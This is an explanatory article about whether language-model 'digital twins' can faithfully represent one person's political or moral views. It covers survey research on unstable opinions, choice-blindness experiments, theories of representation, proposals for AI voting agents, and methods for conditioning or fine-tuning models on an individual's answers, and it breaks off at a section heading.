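# Whether large language models can faithfully represent an individual's political or moral position

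## What it means for a model to represent a person's position

In research on public opinion, a digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a particular real person would. Engineers used the term earlier for computer models of physical products. Survey researchers build twins hoping to ask real people fewer questions. Some reformers want a twin that would read bills and vote on them in its owner's place.

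Both uses depend on how much of a person's position the twin captures. A position here means the person's views on political or moral questions, together with their reasons, priorities, strength of conviction and doubts. A twin might capture most of this, or it might only be good at predicting which answer the person would choose.

### Language models and conditioning

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, and the basic training task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word (*The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, 2026). A model that does this well has learned many regularities in how people write, including which opinions tend to go together. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) infers in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* that such models probably encode information about the policy preferences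 of many kinds of people, and that the right prompt or some further training might bring it out.

To represent one person's position, a model needs conditioning, which means giving it information about that person so that its answers change accordingly. The crudest way is to add a line to the prompt. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, cite the example "You are a democrat. What is your opinion on...". A longer prompt can hold the person's survey answers or an interview transcript. The alternative is to train the model further on what the person has said, which changes the model itself. Berdoz and colleagues did this with the answers of a right-leaning respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large US political survey. Asked whether unequal chances in life are "not really that big a problem", the model disagreed before the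 training and agreed afterwards.

*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every digital twin "by design a lossy representation", because no set of inputs fully captures a person. How much the loss matters depends on what the twin is used for.

### Three tasks that look alike

Writing about simulated people often conflates three tasks: estimating what a population thinks, predicting what one person would answer, and making decisions on that person's behalf. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

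If a town is split evenly over a new bypass, a model that gave every resident the opposite of their real opinion would get the town's poll exactly right and every resident wrong. Real models' errors are less extreme, but they can cancel in the same way. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI systems that impersonate specific people, cites a list of five systematic distortions in digital twins. The first is insufficient individuation, which means that the twins do not differ from one another in the ways the real people do.

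Even a score that compares each digital twin with the person it imitates can hide a failure to capture what distinguishes that person. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular individuals would, using text those individuals had written or their personality scores. In many set-ups, the models' answers stayed close to the population average or to the model's default estimate of how people usually score. Average error could still be low, because guesses near the middle are close for people who are near the middle, though they are far off for unusual people. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits. The same problem applies to political positions. If most voters support a policy, a model that answers "yes" for everyone will score well without distinguishing between them.

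The population task is also difficult. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) that synthetic surveys using digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and for Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that the synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. One would expect this pattern if each twin answered as a typical member of its group. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reports a study in which digital twins also did not yet replicate the views of the individuals they were meant to represent.

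A twin that stands in for someone raises a further problem, because its output now has effects. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to define exactly what makes a good stand-in. They consider a small group looking for common ground on a contested question, such as a universal basic income. Each member writes an opinion, a mediating model drafts a consensus statement, each member criticises the draft, and the mediator revises it. The stand-in is a language model that replaces one of the members.

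Jarrett and colleagues propose judging how well models represent people by comparing outcomes. They compare how good a procedure's final results are expected to be for the participants when the real people take part and when models stand in for them. The score is the largest gap across all the procedures and all the ways of valuing outcomes under consideration. They prefer this to requiring that the model be a clone, which would mean that π̃(u | x), the model's probability of saying u in situation x, equals π*(u | x), the real person's probability of saying it, for every u and every x. They consider the clone test too strong because it demands a match on turns of phrase that don't affect the result, but also too weak because a model that is slightly off at each turn can be far off by the end of the exchange.

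This definition is clear, but a stand-in can meet it while being wrong about anything the procedure ignores. In a yes-or-no vote, for example, a stand-in could be mistaken about every reason the person has and still get a perfect score, because the procedure uses only the vote. In the consensus exercise, people submit written arguments, so a stand-in with the wrong arguments could well change the final statement.

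### Same votes, different agents

Suppose two software agents vote on bills for a woman who has supported the same centre-left party all her adult life. One agent uses only her party affiliation and copies the party's line. The other uses her own views. She wants more public housing because she grew up in it. She goes along with the party's climate bills but worries about their effect on heating costs, and she thinks the unions are usually right about pay but often wrong about schools. If the party agrees with her on every bill in a parliamentary session, the two agents will cast identical votes, and nobody could tell them apart by their vote counts.

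If the party gives up its housing programme to win over a coalition partner, the agent that copies the party's line gives it up too, while the agent that represents the voter's own position keeps voting for it, as she would. A friend might also ask both agents which bill she would sacrifice to save another. The copying agent can give at most the party's answer, which may not be hers.

Before the split, the two agents have the same *predictive accuracy*, meaning their votes match the ones she cast, or would have cast, equally well. They differ in *representational fidelity*, which is how closely a model matches the person's whole position, including the reasons, priorities and doubts behind the answers and how all of these would change. Answers are part of a position, so a twin that keeps getting them wrong also has poor fidelity, but getting them right doesn't establish that its fidelity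 is good.

Most research has measured accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that existing benchmarks mainly establish how well a twin predicts held-out responses (answers the person has given but the model has not seen) or reproduces patterns of behaviour. Such tests can miss whether the model gives the person's own reasons, as the case of the right-leaning survey respondent shows. After training, the model's output agreed that unequal chances are no great problem and added that some inequality is necessary as an incentive for hard work and innovation. The survey data contained no reasons. Berdoz and colleagues rewarded the model for the right final answer, the right format and a rationale of about the right length, so the argument about incentives came from the model. The respondent may hold that view, or may have ticked the box out of resignation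 or religious conviction, or because the question was badly worded.

Fidelity as defined here depends on what the model would answer under various conditions, so in principle it can be tested without first settling whether the model understands anything. A sceptic could reply that fidelity is then only accuracy over a longer list of questions, and that no separate concept is needed. The list would include why the twin holds its position, what it would give up and what would change its mind, and its answers would be compared with the person's. This is partly right, but a tally of votes leaves out these further questions, and some of them concern circumstances that have not come about yet.

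*The Democratic Ontology Deficit* objects from the opposite side, arguing that civic language gets its meaning from roles, obligations and structures of accountability, and that training on the form of language alone strips these away. If so, a model might reproduce all of a citizen's sentences about duty but lack what gave them that meaning. The argument is philosophical and mainly concerns the meaning of institutions. Accepting it would still leave open the practical question of how closely such a model's answers would track the citizen's when her situation changes.

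### Standing for someone and acting for someone

Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), still the usual starting point in political theory, begins by defining "represent" as to "make present again". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, Pitkin then distinguishes four views of what this involves, which call for different ways of judging a representative.

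Two kinds of representation matter most for digital twins. Descriptive representation means *standing for* people by resembling them, and it is judged by how accurate the resemblance is. Substantive representation means *acting for* people, and it is judged by whether the results serve their interests. Either can occur without the other, since an accurate portrait does nothing on its sitter's behalf and a good lawyer need not resemble the client.

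Research on digital twins has mostly tested how closely they resemble a person, but people who want twins to vote are asking them to act on that person's behalf. Closer resemblance may help a twin do this, but it isn't enough. *Political Representation*, a summary in the journal *Raisons politiques*, describes substantive representation as acting in the interest of the represented while staying responsive to their wishes, which rules out both the independent expert and the "mere commissioner". The old dispute between delegates and trustees is about how much weight to give wishes against interests. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) points out that researchers have usually scored AI representatives as delegates, by how well they match stated preferences.

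Laboratory studies can easily overlook Pitkin's other two views of representation. Symbolic representation depends on whether people accept the representative as theirs, and a woman might well reject a twin that had predicted her perfectly. Formalistic representation depends on how the representative gained its authority and whether the people it represents can hold it to account. Accuracy scores measure neither, since a company could build an excellent twin of someone from purchased data without that person ever knowing.

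### Who wants such systems

The best-known political proposal is *augmented democracy*, which the physicist César Hidalgo put forward in 2018 to address citizens' limited attention. In his TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he noted that the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in a single two-year Congress and the Senate more than 3,000, far too many for citizens to vote on directly. Earlier experiments with online direct democracy partly support him. His FAQ, *Augmented Democracy*, describes Decide Madrid, which let residents allocate tens of millions of euros of public investment, but only a few proposals ever drew more than a few dozen votes.

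Hidalgo would give each citizen a software agent, "a representative that represents only you". Its owner supplies data, such as questionnaire answers, reading habits or social media activity, and picks a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. The agent predicts how the owner would vote on each bill. The owner can correct it, have it ask before every decision or let it act without asking. The attraction is that an agent could take each proposal separately, which Gudiño-Rosero calls unbundling. By contrast, a voter who chooses a party for its tax policy has to take its policing policy too.

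Hidalgo proposed unofficial, non-binding trials rather than replacing existing parliaments, and he thought the technology of the time was not ready. Language models have since made the idea easier to try, and Gudiño-Rosero's thesis includes an experiment with Brazilian volunteers. But the proposal is ambiguous in a way that better technology does not fix. Hidalgo promises an agent with a citizen's "nuanced political views", while the task he sets it is to predict votes. He also remarks that if every agent simply copied the representative for its owner's district, the result would be exactly today's democracy. Such agents would predict many people's votes quite well without representing any of those people in particular.

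*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) finds that the research that followed took the same step of training a model to predict a person's preferences so that it could stand in for that person in a collective decision.

Survey researchers have more mundane reasons for simulating people. Fewer people respond to pollsters than before, and reaching the rest is expensive. According to AM 920 The Answer's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys*, one provider prices a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people in the tens of thousands of dollars. Simulated respondents cost far less. Toubia (2025) adds that models do not tire, and that researchers can question them repeatedly and give them scenarios that would harm real participants. Political campaigns are also interested. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, discusses focus groups made up entirely of AI-generated voters,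 though these are usually composites of demographic traits rather than twins of specific people.

Pew Research Center refuses to report AI-generated survey answers as public opinion, and not only because of their error rates. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, says in the center's *Q&A* that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but that the point of polling would still be to ask real people.

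### The questions in order

Whether a model can represent a person's position depends on what a position consists of and whether it is stable enough to copy, because people change their minds and contradict themselves within a single questionnaire. Representing it also depends on what a builder can put into a model about one person, and what each method leaves out.

The next questions are about evidence. If a twin predicts a person's votes, how much of that success could be matched by knowing only the person's party? Does it do as well on survey answers, where party is often a poorer guide, and on moral judgments, where there may be no party line? When its answers are right, does it also get the person's reasons, priorities and degree of conviction right? What kind of test could detect a twin that votes as the person would, but for reasons they would reject? If a twin passed every such test,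 would that entitle it to speak or vote for the person?

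## What a political or moral position consists of and how stable it is

Judging how well a digital twin matches a person requires first deciding what about the person it should match. Survey researchers have usually assumed that people already have opinions on major issues and report them when asked. The evidence is against this for many people on many issues, although researchers still disagree about how many.

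### Three accounts of a position

Suppose a survey asks a nurse whether governments should monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism, and she answers no. On the simplest account, her position is a *stored answer* that she settled on at some point and recalls when asked. A twin then matches her if its answer is also no, and one well-worded question is enough to check.

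Her position might instead be a *disposition*, a tendency to answer in certain ways under certain conditions. She says no most weeks, but she tends to say yes in the days after a bombing, or when the interviewer has just asked about child abuse online. Her position is then the whole pattern, and a twin that said no every time would get part of it wrong. To check the twin, a researcher would have to ask her in different words and at different times.

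Or her position might be what she would hold *after reflection*. If she learned what such monitoring collects and heard good arguments on both sides, she might decide to allow it with a judge's warrant, an answer she has never given anyone. A twin meant to represent this position should then disagree with her survey answer, so a test against that answer would mark the twin's correct answer as an error. Somebody also has to decide how long she reflects, what she reads and whose arguments she hears first, and those choices might change her conclusion. This account suits a trustee better than a delegate bound by stated wishes.

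All three accounts set the same target for someone who has thought an issue through and always says the same thing about it. They differ for people who waver, so it matters how many people do.

### How often people change their answers

The political scientist Philip Converse supplied the classic evidence in 1964, using a study that asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by tossing coins. Their party loyalty was far more stable than their opinion on any policy.

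Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third just as well as their answers in the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the more recent answers should have been the better predictor. He proposed that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. This explanation almost perfectly fitted the answers to a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a settled view on that question. The explanation fitted other issues less well, and he suspected that a few people had really changed their minds on those.

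Converse thought many people held political views, but on different issues. One person might care about race policy and ignore foreign aid, while a neighbour did the opposite. People who raised an issue without prompting gave much more stable answers about it.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reported similar instability but explained it differently. In a 1980 panel, only 45% to 55% of Americans gave the same answer in January and June about relations with Russia or the level of government services. About 30% would have done so by chance. Zaller and Feldman argue that most people hold a mix of *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring either side of an issue. A question brings some of these to mind, more or less at random but with a bias towards whatever the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them. One teacher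 in their 1987 data wanted more government spending in May because the schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention the schools.

Their best evidence comes from asking people what had gone through their minds as they answered. Among people whose remarks all favored the same side across two interviews a month apart, 87% to 96%, depending on the issue, gave the same answer both times. Among people whose remarks were evenly balanced, only 50% to 59% did. These latter groups contained between seven and eleven people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern recurred in most of the other comparisons.

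The consistency of someone's remarks within a single interview barely predicted whether they would later change their answer. The teacher showed no sign of doubt on either occasion. Someone who builds a digital twin by conditioning a model on one interview transcript could easily mistake that kind of certainty for a settled view.

The order of questions can also affect people's answers. Zaller and Feldman cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked a comparable group whether Russia should let American reporters in, the figure was 73%. People can also change their moral choices when they decide more than once which of two patients should get a kidney.

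Thinking longer about a political question may not make people's answers more stable. Zaller and Feldman had half their respondents talk through the ideas in each question before answering it, and predicted that these people's answers would be more stable. The extra thought made no clear difference among the politically aware, and stability was lower among the less aware. The comparison was flawed, because only the other half of the sample could easily opt out of a question that didn't interest them, and many of the less aware did. But Zaller and Feldman also cite experiments by the psychologist Tim Wilson and colleagues in which asking people to give reasons for their attitudes made their reports less reliable. A minute of talking is much less than serious deliberation, so these results don't refute the idea that people have steadier opinions they would find with more thought. They do suggest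 that a builder can't assume a little more thought will reveal a truer position.

Zaller (2012) later conceded that the theory leaves out some attitudes that are harder to shape. Experiments with faked questionnaires suggest which ones these might be.

### Defending answers they never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 passers-by in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements from 1 to 9. Half of them rated general principles and the other half rated issues then in the Swedish news, including the surveillance question above. The researchers had lightly glued a slip with some of the statements to the first page. When a volunteer folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements that meant the opposite, while the ratings stayed on the page. Someone who had strongly agreed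 that governments should forbid mass surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed that they should permit it. The experimenter then had the volunteer read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, counting those who said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. In all, 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants with extreme ratings noticed reversals more often, but nearly a third of reversals at the ends of the scale still went uncorrected. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice a reversal than anyone else.

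People may fail to notice that their answers have been changed, and can even defend the altered ones, an effect researchers call *choice blindness*. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested this on voters shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. While 113 people filled in a questionnaire on twelve issues that divided the left and right coalitions, the experimenter secretly prepared a version with about seven answers changed to favour the other side. Participants were asked to justify around four of the altered answers, and they corrected 22% of them. Then 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp as their own. Their voting intentions moved towards that camp by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with less than 2 points in a control group of 47 whose answers were not changed.

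The study's headline figure, that 48% were willing to consider switching coalitions, overstates how many people shifted because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from a firm intention on one side to a firm intention on the other, and another 19% became undecided.

Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) did not find the same shift in votes when they ran a similar study in Argentina before the 2015 presidential run-off, reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. People again missed most of the altered answers, 60% in 56 face-to-face interviews and 55% in an online version that 3,106 people finished. But nobody in the face-to-face study who had favoured one of the candidates switched. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. People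 also reported less confidence in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they did not ask to change them, so they may have kept some trace of their original view. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to the other side's candidate, at least temporarily.

These results are hard to reconcile with the stored-answer account, at least for policy questions, because someone with a clear stored answer should notice its opposite a few minutes later. Support for a candidate or political camp seems more stable. About half of the Swedish voters whom the false score did not sway mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before. This fits Converse's finding that party loyalty outlasts policy opinions.

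The experiments may still exaggerate how fluid opinions are. A completed form is normally excellent evidence of what one has just said, and people who noticed a discrepancy nearly always assumed that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Someone who defends an altered answer because it appears on their form might not give that answer freely a week later. The findings cast more doubt on people's explanations than on their answers. If people can sincerely explain a choice they never made, a twin that reproduces a person's stated reasons may be reproducing reasons the person made up for the interviewer.

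### What averaging many answers recovers

Some political scientists attribute unstable survey answers to vague questions, since a person with a firm view may tick a slightly different box each time. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued in *The Strength of Issues* that averaging many questions on the same broad subject can reduce this error, and that stable views then turn out to be widespread.

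Suppose each answer is the person's true view plus random noise, and that the views and the noise have equal variance across the population. Even if nobody's view changes, the correlation between people's answers to one question at two different times is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, which makes their views look unstable. Averaging k questions that all measure the same view divides the variance of the noise by k without changing the variance of the views, so the correlation becomes 1/(1 + 1/k). The correlation is 0.8 for four questions and 0.96 for twenty-five, so the same views now look stable.

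In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) accept that averaging removes noise, but point out that this includes any randomness in people's opinions as well as noise from the wording. They therefore looked at who remained unstable after averaging. In a US panel that answered four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976, averaging raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. After averaging, the correlation was 0.88 among people who could correctly say which presidential candidate stood further left on all four issues and 0.36 among those who could not do so on any of them, a gap that vague wording alone would not produce.

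Freeder and colleagues found similar results in other American and British panels, and they estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. Stability also depended on whether people agreed with their own party. This makes a digital twin harder to test, because the people whose answers are stable enough to match largely share their party's positions, so a model could match those answers by knowing only the person's party.

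Averaging also changes what a score measures. Someone who wants to ban abortion and tax the rich heavily can get the same middling score as someone who is lukewarm about both. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) shows that such scores measure how consistently liberal or conservative a person is across issues, and that researchers misread them as summaries of the policies people want. An agent that votes on bills for someone needs to know which policies that person wants.

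Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, split the variation in Americans' answers on prominent issues into three parts. On average, a single left-right dimension accounted for about one seventh, preferences particular to the individual for about three sevenths, and instability for the remaining three sevenths, though the shares differed substantially between types of issue. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* gives a more favorable estimate for the questions it examined, with 76% of the variance valid and most of the rest random error.

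The breakdown by Lauderdale and colleagues is encouraging for digital twins because it leaves a good deal for a twin to learn about a person beyond their ideology. But it seems to conflict with the finding that stable views belong mainly to people who agree with their party. This may be partly because a left-right scale poorly measures stable views that cut across party lines. People with such views score close together in the middle, and correlations are lower among people with similar scores. Freeder and colleagues, who are aware of this weakness of correlations, report similar results with other measures of stability, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

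### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

If people are inconsistent, it seems unfair to expect a twin to predict them perfectly. The obvious yardstick is *retest agreement*, how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. Researchers have measured it on surveys including the long-running American General Social Survey. Dividing a twin's predictive accuracy by retest agreement gives its *normalised accuracy*. A normalised accuracy of 1 means that the twin predicts the person's answers as well as the person's own earlier answers do.

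But a twin's normalised accuracy can exceed 1. Zaller and Feldman imagine someone who answers according to whichever single consideration comes to mind. In their example, 80% of her considerations on an issue favour one side. If she answers yes 80% of the time, and her answers on separate occasions are independent, she says yes twice with probability 0.8² = 0.64 and no twice with probability 0.2² = 0.04, so she agrees with herself on 68% of repeats. A twin that always says yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80/0.68, or about 1.18.

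This happens because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas the twin's constant yes adds no noise. If a person says yes with probability p, where p is at least one half, their two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Always predicting yes is correct with probability p, which is higher by (2p − 1)(1 − p). This advantage is largest at p = 0.75, where it is 12.5 percentage points, and it is zero for people who always say yes (p = 1) or are equally likely to say yes or no (p = 0.5).

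The best possible accuracy depends on what kind of inconsistency lies behind the retest figure, which a single retest cannot reveal. Converse's thirteen in twenty is a retest agreement of 65%. This would result if 30% of people had fixed opinions and 70% chose at random between two answers, since 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65. Nobody could then predict the public's answers with more than 65% accuracy. But retest agreement would also be 65% if everyone leaned one way or the other and gave their usual answer about 77% of the time. A twin that correctly identified each person's leaning would then be right about 77% of the time, so a score of 65% would be about 12 points below the best possible.

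This assumes that the two answers are independent. People who remember what they said last time may repeat it, which raises retest agreement and can eliminate the twin's advantage. Retest agreement is still worth reporting because it shows roughly how much inconsistency there is in the answers a twin has to predict.

### Representing someone who wavers

One could argue that a person who says yes in May and no in June has no position on the issue, so a twin has nothing to represent faithfully. Converse came close to this view about large parts of the electorate. In their study of moral opinions, Hall and colleagues consider a similar rule, which would count an attitude as real only if its holder noticed when someone reversed it. They are reluctant to adopt the rule because it would mean that half the Swedish population has no articulated attitudes on the most visible moral issues of the day.

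The argument works only if a position has to be a single answer. On the disposition account it doesn't, and Zaller and Feldman say that most opinions have "both a central tendency and a variance". A twin could try to reproduce both, but the usual way of scoring would give it a lower score for doing so. If it says yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time at random, as the woman in the example does, it will match her answer on a given occasion only 68% of the time. A twin that always says yes will match her answer 80% of the time, even though it leaves out her doubts.

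Asking the twin for a probability avoids the problem. Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the probability it gives for yes and her actual answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If she says yes 80% of the time, a twin that gives 80% has an average penalty of 0.16, while one that gives 100% averages 0.20, so the twin scores better when it reflects her uncertainty.

A model can match the spread of someone's answers perfectly and still leave out most of their position. One respondent in Zaller and Feldman's data raised much the same conflicting thoughts about guaranteed jobs in both interviews. She believed that people should work for what they get and also that society should help those in need, and she switched sides between the interviews. Someone else might switch because he has never thought about the subject and picks an option to be polite. Both might say yes half the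 time. Her ambivalence is part of her position, whereas he has almost no position, so the sceptical argument is right about him and a twin that gave him a view would be inventing it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about people's reasons as well as their answers.

Some of the spread in a person's answers comes from misreading a question or ticking the wrong end of a scale, and a twin should not copy those mistakes. There is also no single correct spread to aim for, because question order can change the answers as much as it did with the communist reporters. A full account of someone's disposition would cover how they answer in many different contexts, and most people have not answered nearly enough questions to supply one.

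This matters more in voting, because the woman who leans 80% towards yes has only one vote. A twin that always votes yes leaves no record of her doubts, and one that votes yes at random 80% of the time leaves her decision to chance. It would be better for the twin to consult her whenever she is likely to be torn, and Hidalgo's proposal lets owners have their agents ask first. But the twin would then have to identify the issues on which she is torn, which a single interview is unlikely to reveal. She would also have to catch the twin's mistakes. Most of the Swedish voters accepted a false profile as their own, so if the twin told her what she thought, she might well agree even when it was wrong.

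## How a language model is given one person's views

Someone who wants a digital twin of a particular nurse in Ohio can describe her in a language model's prompt or train the model further on things she has said. Both methods start from a small sample of her views, but the twin has to answer any question it is asked. The methods differ mainly in how much each answer depends on information about her rather than on what the model has learned about other people.

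### Facts and self-descriptions

The simplest prompt is a list of demographic facts. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built several AI twins of each of 1,052 US adults. For one of these, the prompt gave the person's ideology, party, race, sex and age in sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." The model can infer how people of that description usually answer a question about gun permits, for example. It gives that typical answer because nothing in the prompt distinguishes the person from others who fit the description. Two people with the same facts get the same twin, apart from random variation in its answers.

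When people write their own descriptions, they choose what to mention. Park and colleagues asked participants for a short paragraph of the kind they might give a stranger. One 20-year-old New Yorker wrote about family, sports, travel and restaurants, but not politics. The model can still try to predict this person's politics from their age, city and class, but that is the demographic method with fewer facts. In the study, these paragraphs predicted survey answers no better than the demographic facts did. People might write more useful descriptions if they knew the model would vote on their behalf.

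### Past answers and interviews

Past survey answers give the model some of the person's actual opinions. If the nurse has said that she distrusts large companies and wants higher hospital spending, the model can infer what she probably thinks about drug prices. How well this works depends on which questions the survey included. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each digital twin one person's answers to some 500 questions. Of these, 279 were about personality and 85 tested cognitive ability. The rest covered economic preferences, reasoning experiments, a pricing study and 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology. There was no section on policy. For predicting someone's view on immigration, 500 answers of this kind may be little more useful than the person's party alone. This may be one reason why the twins' answers tracked people's answers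 less well on political topics than on others.

An interview lets people talk about things that no questionnaire has asked about. Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer that asked each participant fixed questions and improvised follow-ups for about two hours. The transcripts averaged almost 6,500 words. Most of the script covered the person's life story, work, health and money, but it also covered their political views, voting, race and policing.

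A model can use a transcript to find an answer that the person gave in passing, or to infer one from something else they said. One participant more or less answered a survey question about confidence in banks by remarking that "with the way banks have been going lately I don't really trust them." Another called herself very liberal in almost all situations, and a model could infer her view of the death penalty from that. This is much riskier than finding a stated answer, since some very liberal people support the death penalty.

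Park and colleagues had a language model read 200 transcripts and label whether each one stated or implied the answer to each survey question. The transcripts stated the answer to about a tenth of the questions and stated or implied it for 41%. Coverage was much better for facts about people's lives than for their opinions. The transcripts stated the answer to only 2% of questions about political attitudes and votes, and stated or implied it for 26%. For social and moral attitudes, the figures were 1% and 24%. So even after two hours of conversation, the model usually had to answer political and moral questions without clear evidence of what the person thought. These labels are one model's judgment and may miss subtler clues. On questions that the transcripts did not appear to cover, twins given the interviews still did about five points better than twins given only demographic facts.

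A shorter prompt can be almost as informative as a longer one. Park and colleagues lost little accuracy when they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, and even less when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports mixed evidence on compressing survey answers. It sorts each person's answers into three profiles, covering their background, how they approach decisions, and what they value. Such a profile is shorter and easier to read than 500 answers, but somebody, usually a model, has to decide what to keep.

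### Why a twin has to borrow from other people

A twin that answers every question will sometimes have no direct evidence of the person's view, whatever the prompt contains. It then has to rely on patterns learned from other people, even when it reasons from the person's own words. For example, it can infer the nurse's view on drug prices from her distrust of large companies only because the two go together in other people. More information about her lets the model draw on people who resemble her more closely, but it still has to infer her view from theirs.

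Peng and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms. The model starts with a *prior*, its expectation of how people answer, and the information about the person shifts it towards a *posterior*, an expectation for that individual. Suppose that 20% of people who share the nurse's demographic facts support new nuclear power stations. In an interview, she makes a remark that supporters are three times as likely to make as opponents. The odds that she is a supporter rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. A twin that must answer yes or no will still say no. That answer will be wrong for about 43% of the people who share her demographic facts and made the same remark, namely the supporters, who disagree with most of their demographic group.

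The twin's inference in this example was sound, and no other answer would have been right more often. Inferring the nurse's view from other people's does harm when someone treats the result as her own view. When a pollster adds up thousands of such answers, many of the errors may cancel, but only if the twins err in both directions. If the twin casts the nurse's vote, the vote follows the majority view of people like her, and it represents her worst on the issues where she departs from that view.

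Borrowing does more harm when the model is wrong about the group. In Park and colleagues' data, people's attitudes had an average correlation of 0.26 with their ideology. Among twins built from demographic facts, it was 0.57, so ideology predicted the twins' attitudes much better than it predicted people's. Adding interviews and survey answers lowered the correlation to 0.38. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were also biased in consistent directions. For example, the twins' answers showed more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare, and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm, than the answers of the people they represented. The twins tended to be most accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

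It is harder to tell how much a twin relies on group patterns when it has better evidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of Peng and colleagues' full twins differed by an average of 0.132 from those of twins built only from demographic facts, and by 0.252 from those of the real people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that the full twins relied heavily on demographics. They may be right, but two good guesses will often be closer to each other than to an answer that can't be predicted exactly. The result also depends on the model and the information in the prompt. Park and colleagues' twins, which used a newer model given both interviews and survey answers, agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic prediction.

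### Training a model on one person's answers

Berdoz and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, trained a separate copy of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) on the answers of each person or party. The prompt described the model only as the digital twin of a Swiss, German or US voter, so everything else about the person had to come from the training.

The best version of the method had two stages. The first trained the model on written arguments paired with the person's real answers, teaching it to give a rationale followed by a choice. The Swiss and US data contained no arguments, so Berdoz and colleagues had a larger model write several for and against each question. The German parties had already published comments explaining their answers.

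The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score, or reward, was:

reward = 0.25 × format + 0.01 × length + 1 × correct answer

The format score counts correctly placed tags around the rationale and the answer, up to four, so perfect formatting is worth 1 in total. The length score is minus the number of tokens by which the rationale misses a target length. The last term is 1 if the final choice matches the person's answer and 0 otherwise. A perfect attempt therefore scores 2, and a rationale that is 100 tokens too long loses as much as a wrong answer. Only the final answer is scored for its content, so a rationale that the person would reject can still get full marks if it has the right format and length and leads to the right choice.

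The method, called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), then compares the model's eight attempts at the same question. It adjusts each attempt's reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. Suppose all eight have perfect format and length, and six give the right answer. Those six score 2 and the other two score 1, so the average is 1.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The adjusted rewards are about +0.58 for the right attempts and −1.73 for the wrong ones. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

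If only one of the eight responses is right, it gets about +2.65, so a rare success has a large effect. But if all eight give the same wrong answer, their rewards can differ only because of format and length, and the model learns nothing about the person's view. The model therefore has trouble learning an opinion that it never produces. This may help explain why reinforcement learning alone had a lower macro-F1 score than the two stages together in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

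### How close the trained models came

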